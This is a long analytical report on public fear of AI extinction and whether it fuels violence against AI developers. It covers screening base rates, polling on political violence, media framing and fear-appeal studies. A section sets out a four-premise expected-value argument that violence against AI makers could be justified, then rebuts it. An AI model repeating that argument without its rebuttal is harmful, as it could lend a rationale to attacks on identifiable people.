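Suppose 50 million people gravely fear AI and five of them attack someone. The police screen all 50 million with a test that catches every attacker and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless people. The test flags about 500,000 harmless people along with the five attackers, so each person flagged has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an attacker. Even a test that wrongly flagged only one harmless person in a million, which is far more accurate than any test of people's beliefs, would flag 50 harmless people as well as the five attackers.

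The 50 million figure is hypothetical but not unreasonably high. A 2026 Chapman University survey of more than 1,200 US adults found that 51.9% were afraid of AI harming the political process, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*. Nationally, that would be well over 100 million adults, though probably few of them were thinking of extinction.

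Veilleux-Lepage raises this objection to his own argument and answers that grievance is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of violence. It may not even be necessary. Moreno-Gama's lawyers say he was acutely psychotic. If they are right, AI may have determined his choice of target without causing him to attack, and in another decade he might have fixated on something else.

A theory that cannot identify attackers can still help a government. If one fearful person in ten million becomes violent, and the number of fearful people doubles from 50 million to 100 million, there will be about ten attackers instead of five. A government that dealt with the causes of the fear could prevent some of those attacks without knowing who would have committed them. Veilleux-Lepage told the July panel that technology executives too often treat regulation as a concession to extremists, The National reported.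 His theory implies that regulation would weaken extremists by showing people that lawful complaint works.

Abrams recommends focusing narrowly on signs of violent intent when trying to identify individuals. If 1,000 of the 50 million have talked about hurting someone, and four of the five attackers are among them, then one name in 250 is an attacker's. That is 400 times the share in the first list, and 1,000 people are few enough for police to investigate. Friends and colleagues are often the first to notice such signs. Stop AI, for example, warned the police about the member it expelled in November 2025.

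Abrams cites reports that law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible threat to national security. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, warns that treating lawful critics as a security problem strengthens the most radical factions. If residents learn that the police keep files on them for speaking at a zoning meeting, they have good reason to think that taking part is pointless.

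### Does fear of technology go with support for violence?

According to GNET, a 2026 study in *Terrorism and Political Violence* found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among US adults. "Robust" usually means that a result survives changes to the analysis, not that the association is large. Even if fearful people were twice as likely as others to support violence, at 6% compared with 3%, 94% of them would not support it.

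The association is also only a correlation. Fear of technology may lead people to support violence, but distrust of government or time spent online could produce both. The UC Davis researchers have found that people who use social media are more supportive of political violence, and these people may see more frightening posts about AI. Fear of technology is also broader than fear of superintelligence, since a person can dread surveillance or unemployment without expecting anyone to lose control of a machine.

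Surveys do not show a sustained rise in Americans' support for political violence, which might be expected if growing fear of AI were pushing many of them toward it. UC Davis has tracked this support every year since 2022 by asking whether violence is justified to advance any of a list of political objectives. *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence* found that support fell in 2023 and hardly changed in 2024. *Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025*, which had 8,248 respondents, found that the share who thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 objectives rose slightly, from 32.3% in 2024 to 35.6% in 2025, while the share who were highly willing to commit it themselves did not change. *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reported that by mid-2026, a few months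 after the April attacks, support had fallen and willingness to hurt people had dropped across the political spectrum.

There is no sign that fear of AI has raised support for violence in the country as a whole. It could still have raised support within a small group, or other causes could have lowered overall support and hidden the effect.

The figure of a third of the population also needs careful reading, because a long list of questions inflates the total. If a random 2% of people answered "yes" to each of the 20 questions through carelessness or misunderstanding, about 33% would say "yes" at least once. Real answers are not random in this way, since someone who approves of violence for one purpose is more likely to approve of it for another. In *Far Fewer Americans Support Political Violence Than Recent Polls Suggest* (Homeland Security Newswire), a political scientist describes using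 an AI interviewer to ask his own respondents some questions from earlier surveys, and then what they were thinking when they answered. He concludes that much of the apparent support comes from confusion about the questions, since "use of force" can also mean legal pressure. He calls these results very preliminary. The UC Davis survey reduces the risk of that confusion by defining force as physical force that could cause pain or injury. Support almost disappears when researchers ask about specific crimes. The Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of Americans endorse acts such as murdering a political opponent.

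### The argument from extreme stakes

Some people worry less about grievance than about logic. If AI is about to kill everyone, they ask, isn't violence against its makers justified? The argument needs four premises:

1. AI will almost certainly cause human extinction soon unless someone stops it.
2. An attack would make extinction substantially less likely.
3. Nothing less harmful would work as well.
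4. If all this is true, a private person may injure or kill to prevent it.

Critics of AI pessimism usually dispute the first premise, with good reason, but the argument for violence can work even if extinction is not certain. Suppose the risk of extinction is only 1%, and an attack would remove a thousandth of that risk. With eight billion people alive, the attack would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Anyone who reasons only from such calculations could conclude that violence is justified even if they think the risk is low, so persuading people that the risk is 1% rather than 90% would not be enough to prevent violence.

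The second premise is much weaker. High stakes multiply the harm of a mistake as well as the benefit of a success. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of delaying AI enough to lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and a 10% chance of discrediting the campaign for a treaty enough to raise the risk by the same amount. On balance, it raises the risk by 0.009 percentage points, which comes to 720,000 expected deaths. These numbers are also invented, but an attacker has no better ones. He also has to explain why the other companies would not carry on, since the usual argument for inevitability, that rivals will replace anyone who drops out, also applies to anyone who is forced out.

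In his 2022 post "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky warns against desperate schemes partly for the same reasons. PauseAI, whose rules forbid violence, wants an international halt, which no attack on a single company can produce.

The third premise is that lawful means have failed. But by the autumn of 2026, most Americans in one poll favoured slowing AI down, and Anthropic's chief executive had publicly asked for the same thing, so it was hard to argue that persuasion was useless. A militant would answer that laws will come too late, which might be true if superintelligence were a year away. Even then, the failure of peaceful methods would not make violence effective, so his argument would still depend on the second premise.

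The fourth premise comes from the ethics of self-defence. Most people accept that a bystander may use force against a gunman who is about to shoot into a crowd. The gunman's threat is immediate and obvious, and stopping him ends it. An AI researcher, by contrast, intends no harm, contributes a small part to a project whose danger experts dispute, and may be working on safety. The attacker is also the only judge of the case. If a sincere belief in catastrophe were enough to permit killing, it would also permit someone who thinks AI will cure cancer to kill the campaigners delaying it.

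In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argued that evolution has made people good at convincing themselves that their wrongdoing serves everyone. Someone who finds an argument for murder persuasive should therefore conclude that their reasoning has probably gone wrong, even if they cannot find the faulty premise.

### State force and private violence

Yudkowsky's best-known statement about force is a March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and set a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. He would consider exempting systems trained only on problems in biology. If a country outside the agreement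 built a large cluster, he wanted other states to be ready to destroy it from the air. He added that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

Many readers took Yudkowsky's proposal as a call for violence, and in a sense it was, because all law ultimately rests on force. But a state may use force where a private citizen may not, for example to imprison a tax evader. Under the proposal, governments would announce the rule in advance and apply it to everyone, and a country could avoid attack by obeying it. The threat would be meant to make strikes unnecessary. Someone who firebombs a laboratory is enforcing no announced rule, is accountable to nobody and leaves every other laboratory running.

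The proposed strikes could fall on a country that never signed the treaty, which makes them harder to defend as law enforcement, and a government that bombed a nuclear power's data centre might start the catastrophe it feared. These are serious objections to the proposal as foreign policy, but someone can reject it completely without thinking that its author favours attacks by private citizens.

### Do the warnings invite violence anyway?

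Critics answer that a warning can lead people to violence even if its author forbids violence. A reader may accept that everyone is about to die and that force would be justified, but skip the passages about treaties and ethics. Veilleux-Lepage compares this with the animal rights movement, in which some activists argued that laws protecting cruelty were illegitimate and that a higher duty overrode them. He thinks this argument gave a moral justification to people who moved from damaging property to sending letter bombs. He suggests that researchers who say that AI threatens humanity and that governments have failed may be providing the basis for a similar case against individual developers.

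Moreno-Gama is one example for the critics, since he allegedly wrote that he feared extinction and had concluded that he should kill. A very large number of people have heard the same warnings since 2023 and remained peaceful, but an audience of millions may still contain one person who is ready to act. The same is true of warnings about climate change, abortion or war, and few people think that those who sincerely believe in such a danger should keep quiet. It is more reasonable to ask them to explain, wherever they give the warning, why violence would fail and would be wrong. Yudkowsky did this in his 2022 post for a forum of enthusiasts. The TIME article, which had a far larger audience, discussed only the use of force by states.

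People who promote AI can encourage the same inference. Veilleux-Lepage told the July panel that executives who describe AI as both unstoppable and certain to overturn everyone's life create desperation in the people most vulnerable to extremism. Calling AI unstoppable implies that voting, protesting and regulating are useless, which is the militant's third premise. It also implies that sabotage is useless, but a desperate person may not follow the argument that far.

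## How these ideas reach people

Most people first hear about superintelligence from executives, books, films, newspapers and strangers online rather than from technical arguments. Some of these sources describe it as both deadly and unstoppable.

### Company leaders

Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports a study of 12,000 articles that 500 major news outlets published in 2025. Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27%, Nvidia's Jensen Huang 13% and Dario Amodei 4%. Amodei's share has probably grown since, because his calls for a slowdown made news throughout autumn 2026.

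Sam Altman and Elon Musk have both described AI as dangerous and unavoidable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and says Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Altman used the same reasoning in a May 2015 email to Musk, writing that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December.

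James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology executives benefit from warning of a terrible machine while insisting that someone will build it regardless. He says this lets them present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians and ask for enormous sums of money, and for trust in place of oversight. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, O'Sullivan writes, they mean that nobody can stop *them*. He thinks repeating the forecast that the machine will be built helps make it true, because investors fund what seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments hold off regulating for fear of hurting their own companies.

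O'Sullivan also notes that since the middle of the last century, experts have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, which is soon enough to justify investment but distant enough to delay accountability. This argument is weaker now that the expected dates have stopped moving later and models write most of the code at the leading companies. His account of OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 holds up better. Employees recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, backed him. O'Sullivan concludes that it was never about saving humanity. A more cautious reading is that the staff's fears, however sincere, did not outweigh their loyalty, their shares or their belief that Altman was the right person for the job.

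Others make the same charge more bluntly. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which defended themselves by asking for more research into the harm they were already doing, and argues that AI executives direct attention to harm that has not happened yet. In an older CSIS essay, *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis argues that nuclear war became the model for later fears about technology, and that companies and commentators have learned to win attention with frightening stories, which draw larger audiences than happy ones. But Lewis fears that these stories will lead to too much regulation, while O'Sullivan fears that they distract from regulation people need now. Lewis also lists predictions of disaster that failed, such as mass famine, which are a reason to be wary of such predictions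 but are not evidence about AI.

#### Did companies invent the fear?

People worried about AI before today's leading AI companies existed, so the companies' executives did not invent the concern. Katja Grace writes in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that in 2009 she stayed with people in the San Francisco Bay Area who were worried about AI, and that there seemed to be about twenty of them locally. DeepMind, the oldest of today's leading laboratories, was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In a 2016 survey of AI experts that Grace led, the median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from If Anyone Builds It, that they spoke to Altman and Musk before the two founded OpenAI. They also argue that an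 executive's motives have no bearing on how a smart machine would behave.

These dates establish where the idea came from, but an executive can hold a sincere belief and still profit from it. Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows that Altman wrote to Musk in June 2015 about a public letter on regulating AI. He proposed waiting until their new laboratory was under way, then releasing the letter as if the project had set him thinking about safety. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The two men would hardly have needed to discuss the danger this seriously in private if they were inventing it to sell a product, but they were also planning how to present it to the public.

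Some people inside the movement partly accept the charge that AI companies promote fear of doomsday for their own benefit. In the forum discussion *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech*, one participant suggests that Altman may have used the fear to win support for OpenAI, then played it down once safety became less profitable. Another largely agrees but guesses that Altman believed what he was saying in 2015. This participant also notes that AI companies no longer need talk of doomsday to attract investors or engineers. *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their* points out that OpenAI started as a non-profit and that Anthropic was founded by people who thought OpenAI reckless, though it adds that they have ended up doing the same thing.

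Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave the most recent testimony. He wrote that the fear "is not a marketing stunt" and that executives who speak carefully to the press express more fear in private, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and that he still owns OpenAI shares. Nobody can check what he heard in private, but he had little to gain by inventing it, since he also said that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary, and a ban would be unlikely to raise the value of his shares.

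Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* observes that executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI now seem baffled when the public believes their warnings, an awkward side effect if the warnings are marketing.

### Books, films and viral posts

Two works published in 2025 brought the case for catastrophe to an audience well beyond specialist forums. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027* online. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within about two years. In one of its two endings, the companies keep racing and the machines kill everyone, and in the other they slow down and people survive. Video retellings have drawn millions of views. In September, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues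 that any superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction and that governments must halt the work worldwide. The book became a New York Times bestseller, though sales rankings don't show how many buyers finished it or agreed with it. Neither work is fatalistic, despite its bleak reputation, since both make the outcome depend on what people decide.

Film trailers reach people who will never see the films. In the trailer for the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a speaker mentions knowing people who work on AI risk and don't expect their children to reach high school. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) cites the trailer as an example of apocalyptic framing, although the film itself covers AI's possibilities as well as its dangers.

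Audiences can also read AI into a story about something else. In the television drama *Pluribus*, a virus from space joins nearly all of humanity into one contented mind. In The Progressive's *The Return of the Luddites* (2026), a columnist who watched it with her family interprets it as an allegory of an AI takeover. She and her daughters were already uneasy about chatbots in the classroom, so the programme probably gave shape to an existing worry.

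Coxon's resignation had by far the largest recorded audience. He announced it in seven posts on X on September 8, 2026, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were gambling with everyone's lives. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the response to his resignation with the responses to two earlier resignations over safety, by Jan Leike of OpenAI and Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic. The later figure for Coxon comes from *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

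| Who resigned | When | Recorded views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within two days, 169 million within five |

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) described the posts as "seen by 100 million people", but that figure is a count of views. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so one person who scrolls past it three times adds three views.

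All three researchers gave similar warnings, and Coxon was not the most senior. Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had changed. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in the United States in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned, and by September 64% of respondents in one poll opposed building them rapidly. People already angry about their electricity bills may have been readier to listen to someone attacking AI companies. The timing fits this explanation, but people can resent data centres without fearing extinction, and one viral thread is too little evidence to separate this cause from others. Coxon's colleagues also backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. According to paddo, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

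Lichtenberg's other explanation is that a warning can spread for reasons unrelated to its merits. In what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so they repeat it more. In a related process, people who see that many others have endorsed something copy them instead of relying on their own judgment. An accident of timing can start either process. False claims can spread this way as easily as true ones, so Coxon's huge audience does not make his warning more credible than Sharma's.

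### The news

Journalists write about extinction less often than critics of the coverage tend to suggest. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the 16,312 that mentioned a harm from AI and to sort those harms into categories. One article could fall into several categories.

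| Kind of harm | Share of articles that mention any harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal, such as invasion of privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images of children | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental, such as energy and water use | 1.9% |

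About 1,180 articles fell into the existential category, fewer than 3% of the full sample of 42,853, which included articles that mentioned no harm. Right-leaning outlets raised the possibility of such a disaster somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles about harm compared with 6.8%. The true figures could differ because the model made mistakes and Allaham and colleagues could not retrieve most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls.

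This counts against O'Sullivan's claim that talk of superintelligence pushes present suffering into the background. In these articles, harms that AI was already causing or might soon cause received several times as much attention as extinction. O'Sullivan may still be right about governments. He notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strictest duties on developers of very large future models, while workers monitored and disciplined by software still depend on older, weaker laws.

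Smaller studies suggest that the tone darkened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) analysed the kinds of situations described in media coverage, such as one person warning another. Warnings became much more common after the release, and so did vague references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers", which could worry readers without telling them whether the danger was fraud or extinction. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that 9 of 74 articles were mainly about risk, while 16 were about ethics and 10 about regulation. *Disappointment or hype*, a study of three leading American newspapers, found a cautious tone and more interest in everyday uses than in speculative futures. O'Sullivan's complaint that the media treat every improvement as a step toward superhuman machines therefore does not fit those three newspapers well,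 though it may fit other outlets.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three often treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, and compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks this coverage served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. The coverage was not fatalistic about catastrophe, because it left the outcome open, but a reader might still conclude that people can decide only how to live with AI, not whether to build it. The university's account gives no figure for how many articles treated AI's impact as unavoidable.

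Whom reporters interview may matter as much as the words they choose. *AI hype in journalism* describes research finding that reporters relied on government officials and administrators when writing about automation, but on technology executives when writing about "AI". In the three American newspapers, the tone was more positive when the only people discussing a product were those who developed or sold it.

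*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that research on how people talk about AI is still relatively sparse. The articles Allaham and colleagues collected end in October 2024, nearly two years before Coxon's thread and Amodei's proposals put catastrophe on front pages, so the 7% figure may now be far too low.

### Prophets and the Antichrist

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Both groups of writers are dissatisfied with the present world, expect a transformed one soon, and promise people new and better bodies in it. For Moravec and Kurzweil, those bodies are machines in which people's minds live on. Geraci thought the promises also brought AI researchers prestige and funding, much as O'Sullivan now says of the warnings.

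Geraci wrote mostly about hopeful predictions. Predictions of doom also hold that a total transformation is near, but they expect extinction instead of paradise. Their resemblance to prophecy helps explain why such stories feel familiar, and perhaps why they spread, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

The investor Peter Thiel has used religious language against people who want to restrain technology. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he warned of a "luddite antichrist" and a possible Armageddon, in Abrams's summary. In Thiel's account, the Antichrist gains power by promising to protect frightened people from disaster, and this protection is a world government that stops science. By this reasoning, a treaty to ban superintelligence is a step toward tyranny, and people who campaign for it are doing the Antichrist's work, whatever they intend. According to press reports of leaked recordings,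 he named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples. He spoke off the record to a paying audience, so most people who know about the lectures learned of them from those reports. Anyone who accepts his account has a reason to distrust all warnings of catastrophe, however good the evidence.

Many Americans may be receptive to such stories. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% said they were living in the end times, though the question was not about AI. She argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and become more willing to support extreme acts, because ordinary moral rules no longer seem to apply. The Islamic State recruited people with an apocalyptic message, and she sees a parallel in the Zizians, a cult-like group on the fringe of an online community that discusses AI and philosophy. Abrams writes that its leader, Ziz LaSota, came to see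 AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths. But the dead include a landlord, a married couple and a border guard, and no public evidence suggests that anyone killed them to stop AI.

The Spectator reports that Daniel Moreno-Gama, the suspect in the firebombing of Altman's home, used the online name "Butlerian Jihadist". The name refers to a holy war against thinking machines in the distant past of Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. Many peaceful critics of AI make the same joke, so the name is weak evidence of violent intent.

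### Extremist material online

On April 3, 2026, Italian police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome on suspicion of preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Theodore Kaczynski. He ran Nature_Pilled, an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers, and allegedly used it to call for attacks on major institutions and share instructions for making weapons. Lubrano describes him as an anarcho-primitivist, someone who regards civilisation as oppressive and wants people to return to life before industry.

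The account has a large following, but many followers may have come for the pictures of forests and complaints about smartphones, which also appeal to people who never want to hurt anyone. Nobody has published a count of how many followers saw the violent posts or approved of them, and no known attacker has named the account as an inspiration.

In November 2026, Abrams argued in an article for GNET that anti-technology posts on social media can lead to violence, including by extremist groups that take up the grievance to serve a different cause. She supports this with selected cases, which can show that this happens but not how often. Attackers' motives can also be mixed. On May 18, 2026, two teenagers killed three people at a mosque in San Diego and then themselves. According to Abrams's *In the Worldview of the San Diego Mosque Shooters*, they left a manifesto that combined neo-Nazi ideas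 and hatred of women with a strong fear of technology. They chose a mosque, so fear of technology did not determine their target.

Kaczynski's manifesto has circulated on the web for almost as long as the web has existed. *"The Unabomber" Ted Kaczynski Pulls the Plug*, on joebot.xyz, is a first-hand account by a man who found it there in 1997, as a teenager. Its warning about reliance on machines chilled him, and the sense that all of it was inevitable disturbed him most. He still thinks Kaczynski was right about much of this, but he rejects the bombings and became a writer. The International Risk Podcast reports that radical online communities continue to share the manifesto. They include Anti-Tech Resistance, a group since renamed, which wants to dismantle technology by legal and non-violent means. Even people who treat the text as a foundation can therefore reject Kaczynski's methods.

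#### Imitation

Lubrano warns that the attack on Altman could inspire others, just as the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive influenced Altman's attacker. Luigi Mangione, the accused killer, is a "saint" in some extremist circles. The main public evidence that he influenced Moreno-Gama is the remark about "Luigi'ing" technology executives. The remark shows that Moreno-Gama had Mangione in mind, but he could have borrowed a famous name for something he already wanted to do. Many people applauded the killing online. Reality's Last Stand's *Hashtags and Hit Lists* describes a study of online posts in which the Network Contagion Research Institute warned that social media was making violence against corporate figures seem normal. The study did not examine attacks.

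A campaign against Tesla is better evidence that online appeals can lead to attacks. In spring 2025 anarchist blogs circulated a call to attack Tesla, and dealerships in Toulouse, Lyon, Rome, Berlin, Dresden and other European cities were soon damaged. Coincidence is less likely because the attackers had a named target and a season in which to act. However, Musk's work for the US government was provoking large lawful protests at the same time, and Lubrano says the two movements became hard to tell apart. Some of the arsonists might have acted without reading a blog. The campaign also objected to surveillance and environmental damage, not superintelligence.

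### Exposure and persuasion

Views, followers and article counts measure exposure, which is a poor guide to how many people changed their minds because of what they saw. If each person who saw Coxon's thread saw it three times, its 169 million views came from about 56 million people. The thread would have changed roughly 560,000 minds if it persuaded one in a hundred of them, but about 5,600 if it persuaded one in ten thousand. Nobody knows which of these guesses is closer.

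People who already hate technology are more likely to follow Nature_Pilled, so its followers would be more hostile to technology than other people even if the account had never changed anyone's mind. To find out whether it does change minds, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they found the account, and compare them with similar people who never found it. No study seems to have done this for any anti-technology account.

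No study seems to have followed people from hearing an executive call AI unstoppable to deciding that effort is useless. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage warned that such talk breeds desperation in vulnerable people, The National reported, but this is an expert's judgment, not a measurement. It is also unknown whether people who read many warnings become more likely to join a campaign, give up or turn violent over the following years. Experiments on warnings mostly record what people say soon after reading one.

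The order of events is unclear even in the best-documented case. Abrams notes that before the attack on Altman's home, Moreno-Gama told reporters for the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI would probably lead to the end of the human race. The public record does not show where he first came across this idea, or whether anything he read later persuaded him to act on it.

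## What warnings of catastrophe do to fear and the will to act

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by frightening them. Examples include a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet and a book warning that superintelligence will kill everyone unless governments stop it. Psychologists have run experiments on fear appeals, mostly about health, since the 1950s, but researchers have only recently begun to test warnings about AI.

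### Threat and efficacy

The best-known theory of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to the summary in *Assessment of Local Public Health Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza*, people who receive a warning first judge the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or improbable, they ignore the advice that comes with the warning. Otherwise they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they are able to take it. If they believe both, they act to reduce the danger, but if they doubt either, they try to reduce their fear instead by denying the danger or avoiding the subject.

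Suppose a woman reads that superintelligence could kill everyone within ten years. If she thinks this is science fiction, she ignores it. If she believes the warning, and thinks that a treaty would prevent the catastrophe and that letters from voters could help bring one about, she may write to her senator. If she believes the warning but thinks that no treaty would hold, or that nobody reads such letters, the model predicts that she will persuade herself the story is exaggerated or stop reading about AI.

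A fatalist still believes in the threat but thinks no response would work, while someone in denial has stopped believing in the threat. A survey that measured only fear would record the fatalist as worried and the person in denial as calm, even though neither does anything.

### Does fear work without efficacy?

Experts and the organisations that run health campaigns have argued for decades about whether frightening people gets them to act. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

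*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of frightening messages, supports using them. It pooled results from 248 separate samples with 27,372 participants. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, people who saw the more frightening messages were on average 0.29 standard deviations closer to what the messages recommended than the comparison group. With an effect of that size, the average person in the frightened group scores higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

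Frightening messages worked better if they also told people that they could act or that acting would help. The effect was probably between 0.31 and 0.55 with such a statement and between 0.13 and 0.29 without one. Fear alone still worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which it backfired. Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

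Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a less favourable conclusion using stricter criteria. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour rather than stated intentions. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. They advised campaigners to use threats only after a pilot study had shown that their programme raised efficacy. In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (Kok, Peters and colleagues, 2018), the three and two other researchers argued that fear appeals work only in rare circumstances.

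The two sides disagree about whether the effects of threat and efficacy (people's sense that they can act) add or multiply. If they add, fear has some effect on everyone, whereas if they multiply, it has none on a person whose efficacy is zero. Both sides agree that fear has at best a small effect on people who feel unable to act, unless something else raises their efficacy.

Six studies are not many, so the larger review deserves more weight on health campaigns. It is a less reliable guide to warnings about superintelligence because it sorted messages by what they contained, not by what readers already believed. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung without any advice still knows that quitting would help and has some idea of how to quit. Few people know of any comparable step they could take about superintelligence, so leaving out the remedy probably weakens a warning about it more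 than it weakens one about smoking.

The review also found that frightening messages worked better when they recommended doing something once, such as getting a vaccination, than when they recommended a lasting habit, such as exercise. A frightening article about AI should therefore be more likely to get readers to sign a petition than to campaign for years. Messages that stressed how severe a harm was, but not the reader's own risk, changed attitudes and intentions but had an uncertain effect on behaviour (between −0.08 and 0.42). This matters for warnings of extinction, because many readers accept that it would be the most severe harm possible but doubt that it will happen to them.

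### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

After the open letters of 2023, critics complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. An editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Neither side had much evidence at the time.

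Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

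The headlines about existential risk frightened people somewhat, raising participants' rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The critics' claim, however, is about how the same headlines affected people's worry about immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
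|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one figure in the table, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four of those would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed significance, and of the six results only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant. The third experiment found no fall, and it deserves more weight than the second because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. In all groups, people thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones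 and more likely to do so.

That is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make individuals care less about discrimination or fraud, but it doesn't settle what happens in institutions. A participant can rate every risk on a list as high, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and discussing extinction leaves less of it for welfare algorithms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

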